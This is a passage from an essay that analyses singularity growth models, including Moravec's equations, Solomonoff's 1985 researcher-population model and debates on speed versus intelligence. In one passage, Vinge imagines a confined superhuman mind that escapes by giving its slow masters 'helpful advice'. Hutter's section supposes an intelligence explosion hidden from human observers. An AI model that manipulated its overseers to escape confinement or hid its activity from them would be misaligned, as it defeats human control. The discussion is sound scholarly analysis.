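| Exponent | Time to a thousandfold gain | Time to infinity |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.88 years | 2.89 years |
| 1.5 | 5.6 years | 5.8 years |
| 1.1 | 14.4 years | 28.9 years |
| 1.01 | 19.3 years | 289 years |
| 1 | 19.9 years | Never |

With an exponent of 2, the thousandfold gain comes about a day before the singularity. With an exponent of 1.01, the gain comes only eight months sooner than under plain exponential growth, and the singularity is more than 250 years away. A singularity in the equations is therefore little guide to the coming decades unless the exponent is well above 1.

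### Kurzweil's different curve

*The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), the appendix to Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near*, uses the same symbols as Moravec's note but makes computing power proportional to knowledge. Knowledge grows at a rate proportional to computing power, so both grow exponentially. If the money and equipment devoted to computing also grow exponentially, Kurzweil gets the double exponential growth of his law of accelerating returns, which keeps getting faster but always remains finite.

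Kurzweil called the proportional assumption conservative, because innovations generally multiply one another's effects, and he wrote down several alternatives that have a singularity, including dW/dt = W². He preferred the double exponential because it matched the trends to date and because infinite knowledge is hard to imagine when matter and energy are apparently finite. Finite resources are a weak reason to prefer it, since a double exponential would exhaust them too. The historical trends are better evidence, but they come from a period when humans did nearly all the research.

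Moravec and Kurzweil also explain that period differently. In Moravec's equations, humans working at a steady pace produce an exponential Moore's law without any help from computers. In Kurzweil's, the same humans would produce only linear growth, and the exponential arises because better computers were already speeding up research. If Kurzweil is right, part of the acceleration that Yudkowsky expected from machine researchers is already present in Moore's law. Deciding between the two explanations would require a record of how much human effort went into each doubling, not just a record of computing power.

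### The criticisms of November 1999

In November 1999, Finney criticized the V = W² version of Moravec's equations on the extropians list. He doubted that knowledge would keep growing in proportion to total computing power. He argued that returns would diminish and that coordinating more and more computers and people would waste part of their effort.

Billy Brown (1999) disagreed. He thought making faster computers was more like making factories more efficient than like making faster airplanes, because engineers have many ways around a physical constraint. He also expected automation to reduce the losses from coordination by replacing inefficient dealings between people with software.

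The strength of Finney's objection depends on how research grows with computing power. If research grows only as the square root of computing power, for example, four times the computing yields twice the research.

| Computing power | If research is proportional to computing power | If research is proportional to its square root |
|---|---|---|
| V = exp(W) | Infinite at a finite date | Infinite at a later date |
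| V = W² | Infinite at a finite date | Exponential growth |
| V = W | Exponential growth | Slower than exponential |

Returns this poor would remove the singularity from the equation Finney was criticizing, but would only delay it from 2.9 years to 5.8 in the equation that matches Yudkowsky's argument.

Hanson, by then an economist at George Mason University, saw a more serious problem, which was that such exercises "try to reinvent fifty years of economic research" (Hanson 1999). Anyone can write down equations with or without singularities. He thought the best guide to which equations are right was how well each had explained past economic growth, including growth over thousands of years.

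He sketched the usual approach, in which output grows at a rate that depends on several factors multiplied together, such as technology, physical capital and population, each raised to a power below 1. Increasing one factor alone brings diminishing returns, but increasing all of them together brings increasing returns if the powers add up to more than 1. For example, if the only factors are the researchers' thinking speed and their equipment, each with a power of 0.6, doubling one raises the rate of growth by about 52%, while doubling both raises it by about 130%.

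If equipment grows in proportion to output while humans do the research, thinking speed stays fixed, the total power is 0.6, and output grows more slowly than an exponential. If machine researchers make thinking speed grow in proportion to output as well, the total power becomes 1.2, and Moravec's formula gives a singularity after about 14 years on the scale used earlier. Hanson asked, of any fundamental change in the economy, whether the newly changing factor is enough to cause this kind of shift. This is a better question than whether returns diminish, because both sides can accept that each factor has diminishing returns and still disagree about the total.

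Growth economics does not give a single answer. Sandberg describes a standard equation in which knowledge grows at a rate proportional to some power of existing knowledge. Here too, a power above 1 makes knowledge infinite in finite time, and some economists rejected such powers because they considered that impossible. Sandberg objected that a simplified model may describe the approach to a singularity well even if something outside the model intervenes before the end. Other economists have used equations that diverge. In Kremer's model, larger populations produce more technology and better technology supports larger populations, so population grows at a rate proportional to its own square, as speed does in the speed explosion. Hanson's test therefore does not rule out in advance either equations that diverge or equations that do not.

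### The premises

For the series that Yudkowsky described, and for its continuous version, four things have to be true once human-level machine researchers exist.

The argument depends on each doubling of speed taking the same amount of research as the one before. If every doubling took twice as many subjective years as the last, the extra work would cancel the researchers' extra speed, and hardware speed would still double every two calendar years.

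Better hardware must also make each researcher think faster. Lorrey's version of Moore's law, for computers of equivalent cost, does not guarantee this, because cheaper processors need not be faster. Eugene Leitl (1996) complained during the original exchange that memory bandwidth, the rate at which a processor can fetch data, was hardly rising. He also thought demanding software used up most of the improvement in hardware, so users noticed little speedup. His old home computer had started in about a second, while his newer, more powerful one needed a long series of commands before he could begin work. Machine researchers might use hardware more efficiently than the desktop software of 1996, but a program that spends most of its time waiting for data gains little from a faster processor.

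A speed explosion requires that no step in the cycle take a fixed amount of calendar time. If building each new generation of chips took at least six months, there could be at most two generations a year, however fast the researchers thought.

Finally, any physical limit on speed must be far above the starting point. Brown saw no hard limit until signals traveling at the speed of light became the bottleneck, a point he placed well beyond most people's idea of a post-singularity world. Hutter expected physics to prevent a literal infinity but thought existing computers were so far from the limits that the change would still be vast. In the continuous equation, a ceiling at a thousand times the starting speed would stop growth about a day before the predicted singularity, and a ceiling at ten times would stop it more than three months before.

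## Solomonoff's model of researchers bought with ever cheaper computing

In the runaway that Solomonoff described in 1985, cheaper computing lets the same budget buy more machine researchers. Unlike a speed explosion, this runaway could happen even if computers got cheaper but never faster. *Further Reflections on the Timescale of AI* (Hall, 2013) called Solomonoff's model arguably the first formal mathematical model of what people now call the technological singularity.

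Solomonoff had been in artificial intelligence since the field got its name at the 1956 summer workshop at Dartmouth College. In 1960 he introduced algorithmic probability, a theory of prediction that gives the most weight to patterns a short computer program can produce. In *Ray Solomonoff and The New Probability*, his wife, Grace Solomonoff (2026), recalls that as an undergraduate he had called for a conference on the possibilities and dangers of cybernetics, as the subject was usually called before 1956, but nobody responded.

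### The milestones

The article sets out seven milestones, one of them already past, and estimates when the others might follow.

| Milestone | What it is | When Solomonoff expected it |
|---|---|---|
| A | The Dartmouth workshop | 1956 |
| B | A general theory of problem solving | 1 to 50 years after 1985, more probably 2 to 25 |
| C | A machine that can usefully work on improving itself | Perhaps only 5 to 10 years after B |
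| D | A machine that can read almost any English text and use what it reads | About the same time as C |
| E | A machine that solves problems about as well as a human in its chosen fields | A few years after C and D |
| F | A machine with about the capacity of the whole computer science community | Not much more than 10 years after E |
| G | A machine with many times that capacity | Within about 11 years of steady spending |

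Solomonoff considered B the main bottleneck. Few people were working on general theory, and the commercial success of expert systems, programs that apply a large stock of facts about one field, was drawing graduate students away from it. C also looked hard: Allen Newell and Herbert Simon had failed to get their General Problem Solver to improve its own methods, and Douglas Lenat could not get his program Eurisko to devise good rules of thumb for itself.

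Solomonoff's calculation does not rely on self-improvement, which is where Good's intelligence explosion would begin. It starts from Milestone E, a machine about as good as one human researcher, and assumes that people will make many copies. Training the first such machine would be very expensive, but the second would cost little more than its hardware because its owners could copy the first one's memory into it. Solomonoff wanted these machines to work first on mathematics and science, especially computer science, because that work makes the next machines cheaper.

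### The equations

The model has two quantities that change over time *t*, measured in years. The first, *c*, is the size of the computer science community, including both humans and machines, in units of the human community. The second, *x*, is the amount of computing power a dollar buys. Both equal 1 at *t* = 0.

Spending buys machine researchers:

dc/dt = Rx

Here *R* is the rate of spending. If *R* = 1, a year's spending at the starting price would buy machines equal to the entire human community, and if *R* = 0.1 it would buy a tenth of that. The equation has no term for electricity, repairs or replacement.

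Researchers, in turn, make computing cheaper:

d ln x/dt = Ac

The left side is the relative growth rate of *x*, computing power per dollar, and the equation makes this rate proportional to the number of researchers. Solomonoff assumed that the human community alone halves the cost of computing every four years, which gives *A* = ln 2/4, or about 0.173. When there are as many machine researchers as human ones, *c* is 2 and the cost halves every two years.

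To combine the equations, rewrite the second as d*x*/d*t* = *Acx* and divide the first by it. Time drops out, leaving

Ac dc = R dx

Adding up both sides from the start, where *c* and *x* are both 1, gives *A*(*c*² − 1)/2 = *R*(*x* − 1). The rate at which the community grows is *Rx*, so

dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R

The last term is what the budget would buy if the price never changed. The other term is the extra amount the budget buys because the price has fallen, and it starts at zero. If *R* is zero, nobody buys any machines, *c* stays at 1, and the cost of computing keeps halving every four years.

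For any positive *R*, the squared term makes *c* reach infinity at a definite date, just as speed does in the speed explosion. Once *c* is large, the other terms have little effect and the community grows at a percentage rate of about *Ac*/2, so each doubling takes half as long as the last. With *R* = 0.1, the community takes about seven months to grow from 10 to 20 times its original size, and another three and a half months to reach 40 times. All the doublings after it reaches 10 times its original size take about fourteen months in total.

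The time to the infinity point, when *R* is greater than *A*/2, is

T = (2/(Ak)) arctan k, where k² = 2R/A − 1

For smaller budgets, *k*² is negative, and a hyperbolic function replaces the arctangent in a similar formula. The times printed in the article, which Sandberg repeats in his survey, are about a tenth of a year too long, but this does not affect the argument.

| Rate of spending, R | Printed time to infinity | Exact time to infinity |
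|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.62 years | 4.52 years |
| 0.1 | 11.11 years | 11.00 years |
| 0.01 | 21.51 years | 21.38 years |

The size of the budget has surprisingly little effect on when the infinity point arrives. Cutting the budget from 1 to 0.1 delays it by six and a half years, and cutting further to 0.01 delays it by another ten. Human researchers alone would make computing ten times cheaper in about 13 years, after which a tenth of the budget would buy as much as the full budget did at the start. A tenfold cut can therefore never delay the infinity point by more than about 13 years.

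Most of the growth comes very late. The next table shows the size of the community, *c*, in Solomonoff's model and under two simpler assumptions about the price of computing, all with *R* = 0.1.

| Years from the start | Price never changes | Price halves every four years | Price falls faster as the community grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 8 | 1.8 | 2.7 | 3.8 |
| 10 | 2.0 | 3.7 | 11.6 |
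| 10.9 | 2.1 | 4.2 | 118 |

For the first four years, someone watching the size of the community could hardly tell the runaway from an ordinary Moore's law.

### Dating the infinity point

To attach dates to this model, Solomonoff guessed that hardware with the computing power of one human brain cost ten million dollars in 1985. He estimated that at most several thousand scientists and engineers actually advance computer science, and he allowed for ten thousand machines, which would have cost 100 billion dollars in 1985. If the price halved every four years, it would fall a thousandfold in about forty years, so the machines would cost 100 million dollars in 2025. A budget of ten million dollars a year would then be a tenth of that price (*R* = 0.1), and the infinity point would come eleven years later, in about 2036. By then the buyers would have spent about 110 million dollars.

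The calculation estimates when the hardware will be available, and it assumes that a Milestone E machine will exist by 2025 to run on it. Solomonoff's range for Milestone B allowed for a much later date. If the software were ready only in 2045, the price of computing would have halved five more times, the same ten million dollars a year would correspond to *R* = 3.2, and the infinity point would follow in 2.7 years. A twenty-year delay in the software would therefore postpone the infinity point by only about twelve years, but the transition would be much more abrupt.

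Özkural (2011), in *Diverse Consequences of Algorithmic Probability*, considered the energy needed to run the machines, which the equations leave out. He estimated that the brain performs about 5 trillion operations per second per watt, roughly 800 times as many as the graphics chips of the time. Chips would match the brain's efficiency by 2023 if they improved as fast as Nvidia projected, or by 2026 on a slower historical trend. After that, simulating a researcher's brain would take less energy than the brain itself, and demand for cheap intellectual work would lead people to run such simulations. The argument still depends on somebody working out how to simulate a whole brain, so it doesn't remove the software bottleneck.

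Solomonoff did not expect the equations to hold all the way to infinity. He thought the assumption most likely to fail was that costs would keep falling exponentially. They had done so only because radically new technologies kept arriving: vacuum tubes, then transistors, then integrated circuits, then large-scale integrated circuits. He foresaw several more, enough for "several more orders of magnitude". He wrote that expecting anything beyond those rested only on a faith based on past performance.

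Even so, he thought it very likely that the community would grow by a factor of at least 100 in those eleven years. That growth still depends on large improvements in hardware. For *c* to reach 100 in his equations, computing must become nearly 9,000 times cheaper after 2025, on top of the thousandfold fall before it, for a total of almost seven orders of magnitude since 1985. The last thirteen halvings would have taken 52 years at the old pace, but in the model they take less than eleven. By the time *c* reaches 100, about six weeks before the infinity point, the cost of computing is halving every two weeks, which is too fast for anyone to build a new factory between halvings.

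Sandberg pointed out that the model describes one technological community, not the growth of technology or the economy in general. But Solomonoff was most interested in the effect on everyone else. He asked readers to imagine a single year that brought relativity, quantum mechanics, automobiles, airplanes, large rockets, fission power, fusion bombs, lasers and digital computers, all of which had arrived over the previous hundred years.

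### More researchers, none of them faster

The variable *c* counts researchers, and none of them thinks faster or better than the first machine of Milestone E, so the model describes a population explosion. Chalmers credits the article with the speed argument, and so does Hutter, who bases Yudkowsky's version of it on what he calls "Solomonoff's law".

The two runaway processes are easy to confuse because they have nearly the same equation, and a hundred times the computing power could mean either one machine running a hundred times as fast or a hundred machines running at the old speed. Solomonoff described the second case, in which he wrote of constructing ten thousand duplicates of the original machine. He also expected the cheapest way to match the brain to be a large parallel computer, which does many calculations side by side, because the serial machines of his day seemed to have less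 capacity than a brain.

In a speed explosion, each researcher has unlimited time to think before the final date, which is why Yudkowsky could tell Hanson that no problem would be too hard for them. In Solomonoff's population explosion, with *R* = 0.1, a researcher who starts work at *t* = 0 has had eleven years to think by the infinity point, the same as everyone else. Suppose a proof takes thirty years of thought, and each step depends on the one before. A researcher running at ten times human speed finishes it in three years, but even ten million researchers at human speed don't finish it before the infinity point. Someone who expects only the population to explode therefore can't give Yudkowsky's reply to Hanson.

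### When number can stand in for speed

In one calendar year, *c* researchers do *c* researcher-years of work, and so does a single researcher running *c* times faster. The group and the single researcher make equal progress only if research divides perfectly, so that the parts can all be done at the same time, nobody repeats anyone else's work, and nobody loses time keeping the others informed.

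Özkural considered the second of these conditions while thinking about Solomonoff's infinity point. Researchers who do not share information waste time searching the same possibilities, as when several people independently invent the same thing within a short time. He thought this waste would matter more as the problems got harder, and that by Milestone F patent and copyright restrictions might be a serious bottleneck. He proposed sharing knowledge more freely, for example through free software licenses. That would reduce duplication, but it wouldn't help with steps that have to come in order.

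A single number, the parallel exponent λ, can express how well research divides. Let *c* researchers make as much progress as one researcher running *c*^λ times as fast. If λ is 1, research divides perfectly. If λ is 1/2, a hundred researchers achieve only as much as one researcher running ten times as fast. Solomonoff's second equation then becomes d ln *x*/d*t* = *Ac*^λ, and the same steps as before lead to

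dc/dt = A(c^(1+λ) − 1)/(1 + λ) + R

This still reaches infinity at a definite date for any positive λ, because the exponent 1 + λ is greater than 1. Imperfect division of the work therefore changes the date of the population explosion in the equations but doesn't prevent it. With *R* = 0.1 and λ = 1/2, the infinity point comes after 18 years instead of 11. If the same spending made a fixed group of researchers faster instead of adding new ones, the wait would be 11 years for any λ, so the two explosions follow the same timetable only when λ is 1.

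Solomonoff's picture of a century of inventions in one year relies on the same condition. If λ were 1/2, a scientific community 100 times as large would produce ten years of progress in a year. Whatever the value of λ, some of the items on his list could not have arrived together. For example, physicists needed quantum mechanics before they could work out how to build a laser.

Recent writers still rely on large numbers of machine researchers. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that soon after AI can fully automate AI research, we will be able to run orders of magnitude more machine researchers than there are leading human ones, and that progress will be much faster as a result. A reader commenting on the newsletter Interconnects also considers speed, imagining 200,000 copies that each run at 40 times human speed and counting them as about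 8 million parallel workers. Multiplying the two figures gives the right amount of work, but it gives the right amount of progress only if λ is 1. If λ is 1/2, the 200,000 fast researchers would achieve more than six times as much as 8 million at human speed, because they would lose less by working in parallel.

How well research can be divided in practice is an empirical question, and Solomonoff assumes an answer in his article. He had second thoughts after it was too late to change the text.

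### "Two experts in the same head"

The published article ends with two afterthoughts that would shift its forecast in opposite directions. The first is that the hardware for one human-level machine might cost 3 to 10 times as much as Solomonoff had estimated. If hardware costs halve every four years, that would delay the start of the runaway by 6 to 13 years.

In the second, Solomonoff suggested that he had overestimated the hardware needed to match the computer science community by at least as large a factor, and probably by much more. He now thought that a machine with *n* times the processing capacity would be much more than *n* times as productive. He argued that two scientists produce about twice as much as one if they work more or less independently, but far more if they communicate very well, even though they communicate mostly through the narrow channel of words and have little access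 to concepts the other cannot put into words. He thought it would be better to have "two experts in the same head" than two in the same room, because every part of one large machine could have rapid access to every other part in full detail.

In the equation above, this amounts to a λ greater than 1 for a single large machine. If λ were 1.5, for example, the infinity point would come after about 8.4 years instead of 11. The afterthought also shifts the argument from having more researchers towards having better ones. A computer scientist and a physicist who share an office can tell each other what they know, but a single mind that knows both subjects may notice a connection that neither of them would have thought to mention.

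This does not go as far as Good's argument, in which a better designer produces a better machine. Here the improvement comes from putting more hardware into one mind, and someone would still have to find a design that uses it well. If such designs exist, each fall in the price of computing would make a more capable machine affordable, that machine would bring the price down further, and quality would rise along with size.

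The evidence for this is thin. Solomonoff inferred the benefit of a very wide channel from the benefit of a very narrow one, but the first few words that two experts exchange may already bring most of the gain. His article also cites a theory that counts against it, by Marvin Minsky, who was then finishing *The Society of Mind*. The book describes the brain as many small problem solvers that work in parallel and communicate fairly rarely. If Minsky was right, a human expert's mind already works somewhat like a group of people, without every part having access to all the others.

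## Whether faster thinking can replace smarter thinking

A faster computer gives a machine researcher more time to think in every calendar year. How much that time helps depends on what the researcher could eventually work out. The early writers disagreed about this, and some changed their minds.

### A dog's mind at high speed

In *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity* (1993), a web copy of the NASA symposium paper, Vinge imagined running a dog's mind very fast and asked, "Would a thousand years of doggy living add up to any human insight?" At a million times normal speed, those thousand years would take less than nine hours, but the dog would still think like a dog. Vinge added that the result might be different if somebody cleverly rewired the dog's mind first.

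The question came up in an argument about whether people could confine a superhuman machine and use its results safely, as the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler had proposed. Vinge asked readers to imagine being locked in their homes, with a limited data link to masters who think a million times more slowly. He argued that within a few years of their own time, the prisoners would surely think of "helpful advice" that would incidentally set them free. Two of those years would be about a minute for the masters. Vinge used this example to illustrate "weak superhumanity", a humanlike mind that is only faster. He therefore considered speed alone dangerous, although he expected such a mind to burn out within a few weeks of outside time (three weeks would give it more than 57,000 years to think).

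The prisoner already understands locks and people and needs only time, while the dog lacks abilities that more time would not give it. Machine engineers in a speed explosion are more like the prisoner, because by assumption they can already design faster chips. The dog example therefore does not count against the hardware loop itself, but it is a reason to expect no more from the loop than a great many years of human-level thought.

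People could still accomplish a lot in those years because, unlike dogs, they write down what they learn. Engineers with enough time might even discover how to build a better mind. Max More, a founder of the extropian movement, doubted this in 1998. He accepted that a machine with human-level intelligence could become weakly superhuman just by running faster. But human cognitive scientists already had human-level intelligence and had not raised it to a higher level, so he saw no reason why machines should do better.

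In *Singularity Analysis*, Yudkowsky (1998) called More's doubt about the step from human-level to far greater intelligence the best objection anyone had raised, and conceded several times that More could be right. Still, cognitive science is young, and researchers who thought a million times as fast as humans could do a century's thinking about it in less than an hour. Human scientists' failures so far are weak evidence about what such researchers could do, unless the missing idea is one that no human-level mind can have.

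### What a mind finds obvious

In a December 1996 message to the extropians list, Yudkowsky quoted a definition of smartness from "Staring into the Singularity". Under this definition, smartness depends on what a mind sees as obvious, what it finds obvious in retrospect, what it can invent and what it can comprehend. These in turn depend on the mind's "semantic primitives", the ideas it can handle as single units. For example, a fluent reader takes in a whole word where a beginner has to spell it out.

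He compared the gap between inventing and comprehending to the distinction in computer science between problems that a computer can solve quickly and problems for which it can quickly check a proposed answer. The comparison suggests why speed may be a poor substitute for smartness. Suppose an invention requires the right answers to 100 yes-or-no questions, and nobody can tell whether a set of answers works until all of them are right. Every additional question doubles the number of combinations, so a mind that runs a million times as fast can handle only twenty more questions in the same time. A mind that finds half of the 100 answers obvious saves as much work as it would by running about a quadrillion times as fast. Real inventors rarely search this blindly, because they can usually learn something from a design that almost works, and the more they learn this way, the more extra speed helps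 them.

In the same message, Yudkowsky also argued that computing power could produce smartness. He thought that with enough of it, a mind could turn its most complicated ideas into single units, so that everything it had been able to invent would become obvious. It could take in all human knowledge at once, as people take in a picture. He called this a "Perceptual Transcend", and left open whether such a mind could go on to invent new kinds of thought. He said he had come up with the idea in maybe thirty seconds. It requires more than running the old mind faster, because somebody has to work out how to build the new units.

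In a 2005 talk, Vinge considered the possibility that the effectiveness of software can grow only in proportion to the logarithm of the hardware's speed and capacity. Going from a thousand units of hardware to a million would then double the software's effectiveness, and doubling it again would take a trillion units. He offered this as one way the singularity might fail to happen. The symptoms would include failing software projects and software too poor to support radical research on hardware. He still thought the singularity was the most likely future short of a catastrophe.

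If Vinge's rule applied to machine researchers, it would slow the hardware loop drastically. Suppose each doubling of hardware adds a tenth of the researchers' original productivity. Successive doublings then take 2, 1.82, 1.67, 1.54, ... years. Twenty of them take about 23 years, compared with 40 if productivity never rises and just under four in the speed explosion. The total time grows without limit as the doublings continue. A researcher who runs twice as fast has twice as many thoughts in the same time, so for the rule to hold, the later thoughts would have to be worth much less than the earlier ones.

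### Discoveries that have to come in order

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky attributed the difference between the eleventh and twenty-first centuries mostly to time. Nobody could have invented the jet airplane at the same time as the internal combustion engine, or the transistor before someone had discovered electricity. He used the term "serial causal depth" for the length of a chain of events in which each depends on the one before. Researchers who think faster can get through such a chain sooner, but adding more researchers mostly doesn't speed it up.

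He saw a sign of this in Intel's behavior. The company spent about 17% of its sales on research and could have hired twice as many researchers, though not easily, to bring out new chips twice as fast, but it had not done so. He inferred that Intel expected most of its future gains to come from discoveries that had to build on other discoveries. Carl Shulman, who commented on a draft, suggested that Intel might also have been waiting for others to make discoveries.

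Brains have very little serial depth. A neuron can fire only about a hundred times per second, so whatever a person does in one second, such as recognizing a face, can take at most about a hundred sequential steps, however many neurons take part. A 2013 processor could perform about 10¹⁴ sequential steps in a day. If people had talked without a break for the past 150,000 years, making one remark every five seconds, they would have made only about 10¹² remarks. This comparison overstates the processor's advantage, because one of its steps may be a single multiplication, while a remark can convey an idea. But most human time contains little sequential thought. Yudkowsky guessed that it had taken him about twenty days of sequential thought to get from the views he held sixteen years earlier to his views in 2013.

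Extra computing can also improve the quality of an answer. Hutter pointed out that many AI methods are "anytime algorithms", which give better results with more computing. For simple, well-defined search and planning problems, some find the best possible answer with unlimited computing. In more realistic situations, especially where the program has to learn, they usually level off below the best answer.

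In chess, a huge gain in speed lets a computer search only slightly deeper, but the extra depth can still decide a game. If every position offers 30 moves, looking one half-move further ahead takes 30 times as much work, so a computer a million times as fast can look about four half-moves further. Depth grows with the logarithm of speed, much as in Vinge's rule, but four more half-moves may be enough to find a checkmate that the opponent missed. Yudkowsky's 1998 essay cites the chess computer Deep Thought as proof that enough brute-force search can improve quality.

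Yudkowsky also imagined combining the world champion Garry Kasparov with the chess computer Deep Blue. Kasparov would wonder how to get a queen onto a certain square, pause for a fraction of a second while the computer examined a million moves, and then continue with the results in mind. Yudkowsky thought a human-level machine would have this advantage in many fields, and so would be well above human level in practice. A machine that got stuck could also search ten times as widely by thinking a tenth as fast, though he warned that this might not help if the obstacle lay deep in its design.

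Vinge also gave a reason to value speed in the paper where he discussed the sped-up dog mind. Natural selection tests a new adaptation by letting animals live or die with it, while people can try out possibilities in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times as fast. Vinge expected that running such simulations much faster would take us as far from our human past as we are from other animals. If he was right, part of the difference in quality between humans and animals comes from speed. But this is the speed of human thought compared with evolution, and running a dog's mind faster does not give it the ability to simulate.

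### Why quantity ranks below speed, and speed below quality

By 2013 Yudkowsky no longer expected faster hardware to matter much in an intelligence explosion, and wrote that "sped-up humans would not constitute superintelligences". He summarized his view of minds in an informal ranking:

quantity < (size, speed) < quality

Quantity is the number of minds, size is how much hardware each mind has, and quality is how well it uses that hardware. The ranking concerns the best use of a fixed amount of computing power. It was a response to Hanson, who had modeled an economy in which copies of human minds multiply without becoming faster, larger or better.

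Speed ranks above quantity because one fast processor can do the work of several slow ones by switching between their tasks, but the reverse is not always possible. Size similarly ranks above quantity, because dividing a processor into ten parts that communicate poorly never improves its performance and often makes it much worse. Yudkowsky thought that employing ten times as many researchers with brains a fifth of the size would probably bring no net gain.

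He argued that the quality of thinking matters more than its speed, because no number of chimpanzees can do a human's intellectual work. In computing, he claimed, a modern program on a ten-year-old computer usually beats a ten-year-old program on a modern computer, at least in fields where performance is visibly improving. He also observed that the dominant species on the planet does not have the fastest neurons.

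Hanson replied that he had left speed, size and quality out of his model because every model has to leave out something important, not because he assumed they were negligible. Yudkowsky accepted the general point but thought this omission made Hanson's growth estimates predictably too low.

The ranking does not show how much better a design must be to match a given increase in speed. Ten years of better software may be worth more than ten years of better hardware, but a slightly better design could still be worth less than a millionfold increase in speed. In a speed explosion, designers become faster whether or not anyone finds a better design for a mind. The ranking gives them a reason to look for one, but it cannot show that speed alone would achieve little.

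The history of science gives some evidence for ranking quantity last. Yudkowsky thought the period from 1970 to 2010 had brought no more change than the period from 1930 to 1970, despite a vast increase in the number of scientists, and that an extra decade was worth much more than extra people. He acknowledged that this kind of sociology was not really his field. The pattern would be explained if discoveries have to come in order, if problems keep getting harder, or if human failings slow science down, as when older scientists defend their theories until they retire. Machines might not have those failings, in which case a large population of them would do better than the human record suggests.

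### Kasparov against fifty thousand people

In 1999 Kasparov played a game over the Internet against a World Team that chose its moves by vote, with advice from four young chess stars. More than 50,000 people took part at least once, and about 5,000 voted on a typical move. Kasparov won after four months and 62 moves, and said he had never put so much effort into a game.

Yudkowsky used the game to show both the benefits and the limits of having many players. The team played much better than its best members could have individually. But its 5,000 players, whose brains together had about 10¹⁸ synapses (connections between neurons), lost to one player whose brain had about 10¹⁴. He acknowledged that this comparison was in some ways unfair, since many of the voters were too weak to contribute much.

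Yudkowsky later acknowledged in a footnote that the evidence was "substantially" weakened because Kasparov had been reading the team's online discussions, while the team had no access to his thoughts. Kasparov also sometimes consulted two other players, and the team used chess programs, so neither side's strength came only from the brains being compared.

The team made its decisive mistake on its 54th move, when later computer analysis showed it could still have forced a draw. Three of its four advisers recommended moves that would have drawn, but the voters followed the fourth. Better coordination could prevent a team from rejecting a good answer it has already found, and machines that copied one member's skill or analysis into all the others might do better still.

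Everyone in the game against Kasparov thought at human speed, so it tested whether having more players could make up for less skill. It provides no evidence on how well an average player who had a thousand years to consider each move would have done against him.

### Faster according to whose clock

Hutter uses "speed explosion" to mean any rapid growth in computing resources. Its effect on intelligence depends on what speeds up. He considers an agent that receives information from an environment and acts on it.

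If the agent and its environment speed up together, the agent still receives the same information and has the same amount of thinking time before each action. It could not detect the speedup without an outside clock.

If the agent speeds up but its environment does not, it has longer to think about each observation but receives less new information per hour of thinking. Its decisions should become better reasoned, though Hutter suspected a limit to how much anyone can do with a given amount of information. Suppose two equally good chess players each get an hour in a tournament game, but one thinks a hundred times as fast. She has the equivalent of a hundred hours to think and will probably win. If the organizers measured each player's subjective time instead, the players would be equal again.

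If only the environment speeds up, the agent learns more before each decision but has less time to reason about it. Hutter compared this to working with very slow colleagues who suddenly become faster. The extra information helps until there is more of it than the agent can process.

The remaining possibility is to use the new computing power to run more agents. Each has the same resources as before, so no individual becomes much more intelligent. The society as a whole may produce more inventions per year, and it might count as a single organism more intelligent than its members, as an ant colony seems to be. Hutter doubted that this could continue without limit, and saw no clear link between how many people take part in a decision and how intelligent it is.

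From these cases he concluded that an intelligence explosion might go unobserved. The insiders, minds that run as software, would not experience one if their whole world sped up with them, or if it only gained more inhabitants. The outsiders, ordinary humans, could at first record what was happening and study it in slow motion, but they would fall further and further behind. The insiders might slow down to talk to them, but a human brain can absorb only a limited amount of information.

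Eventually the outsiders' recording equipment could not keep up either, and the activity might look like noise. Hutter argues that a society has good reasons to compress its information, and by a result from information theory, perfectly compressed information is indistinguishable from random noise. The outsiders could still measure coarse physical properties of the machine, but he doubts that they would connect these with intelligence.

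Hutter asked whether an intelligence explosion that neither insiders nor outsiders experience has happened at all. If the insiders' world has only become faster or more populated, they are not overlooking anything, since no individual among them has become more intelligent. The outsiders could send in unsolved mathematical problems and count the correct proofs that come back, since people can often check an answer they could never have found. Many correct proofs would show that something extraordinary was happening inside, but the outsiders still could not tell whether the proofs came from better minds or from ordinary ones that had ten thousand years to work.

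Hutter distinguished speed from intelligence. He wrote that humans are more intelligent than dogs but not faster, even if nobody can say exactly why. But he thought it hard to draw a clear boundary between the two, and if intelligence has an upper limit, minds that reach it could differ only in speed and information.

### Faster and smarter together

Chalmers avoided the boundary problem by stipulating that speed alone does not count as intelligence. The table shows his example that combines the two. Every two subjective years yield a machine twice as fast and 10% more intelligent than the last, so the process approaches its limit at four calendar years.

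| Generations completed | Time left before the limit | Speed compared with the start | Intelligence compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6.5 weeks | 32 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 34 hours | 1,024 | 2.6 |
| 20 | 2 minutes | 1,048,576 | 6.7 |

Speed increases far more than intelligence. Without the gains in intelligence, every generation would still arrive on the same date, but the last engineers would be no smarter than the first. They would be weakly superhuman, in Vinge's terms. After twenty generations, they would have done forty years of thinking and could do a million more years of it in each calendar year that followed.

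Without the gains in speed, the same rise in intelligence takes 40 years, as in the earlier example of 10% every two years. Faster hardware can make a large difference even if it never becomes infinitely fast. Suppose speed stops rising at some point, while each generation is still 10% more intelligent than the last and takes two subjective years to design. The next table shows how long the 49 generations needed for a hundredfold gain in intelligence would take.

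| Where speed levels off | Time to a hundredfold gain in intelligence |
|---|---|
| At the starting speed | 98 years |
| At 8 times the starting speed | 15 years |
| At about a thousand times | 4 years and 26 days |
| At about a million times | 4 years and 27 minutes |

Even three doublings in speed, an eightfold increase, would bring the hundredfold gain forward by more than eighty years. Increasing the speed further, from a thousand times to a million times, would save less than four weeks, because most of the four years passes during the first few doublings, when the engineers are still fairly slow.

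Speed therefore determines when these machines arrive, but whether they differ in kind from a fast human depends on their intelligence. A score 6.7 times as high does not guarantee such a difference, because the ratio depends on the scale used. A more concrete test, suggested by Yudkowsky's 1996 definition, is whether the new machines find obvious what the best human researchers could never comprehend, however long they had.

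## How much research each doubling of computing speed takes

In the series that Yudkowsky gave Hanson in November 1996, every doubling of computing speed takes two subjective years. Kitchen replied that computers were already being used to design new computers. Designers used software to route a new chip's wiring and check it for errors, simulators to predict how the chip would behave and how hot it would get, and even spreadsheets. These tools improved whenever computers did, and the number of designers had also grown considerably over the previous few decades. The familiar two-year doubling was therefore achieved by a growing workforce with improving tools, and nobody had observed how long a doubling would take a fixed group of unaided minds.

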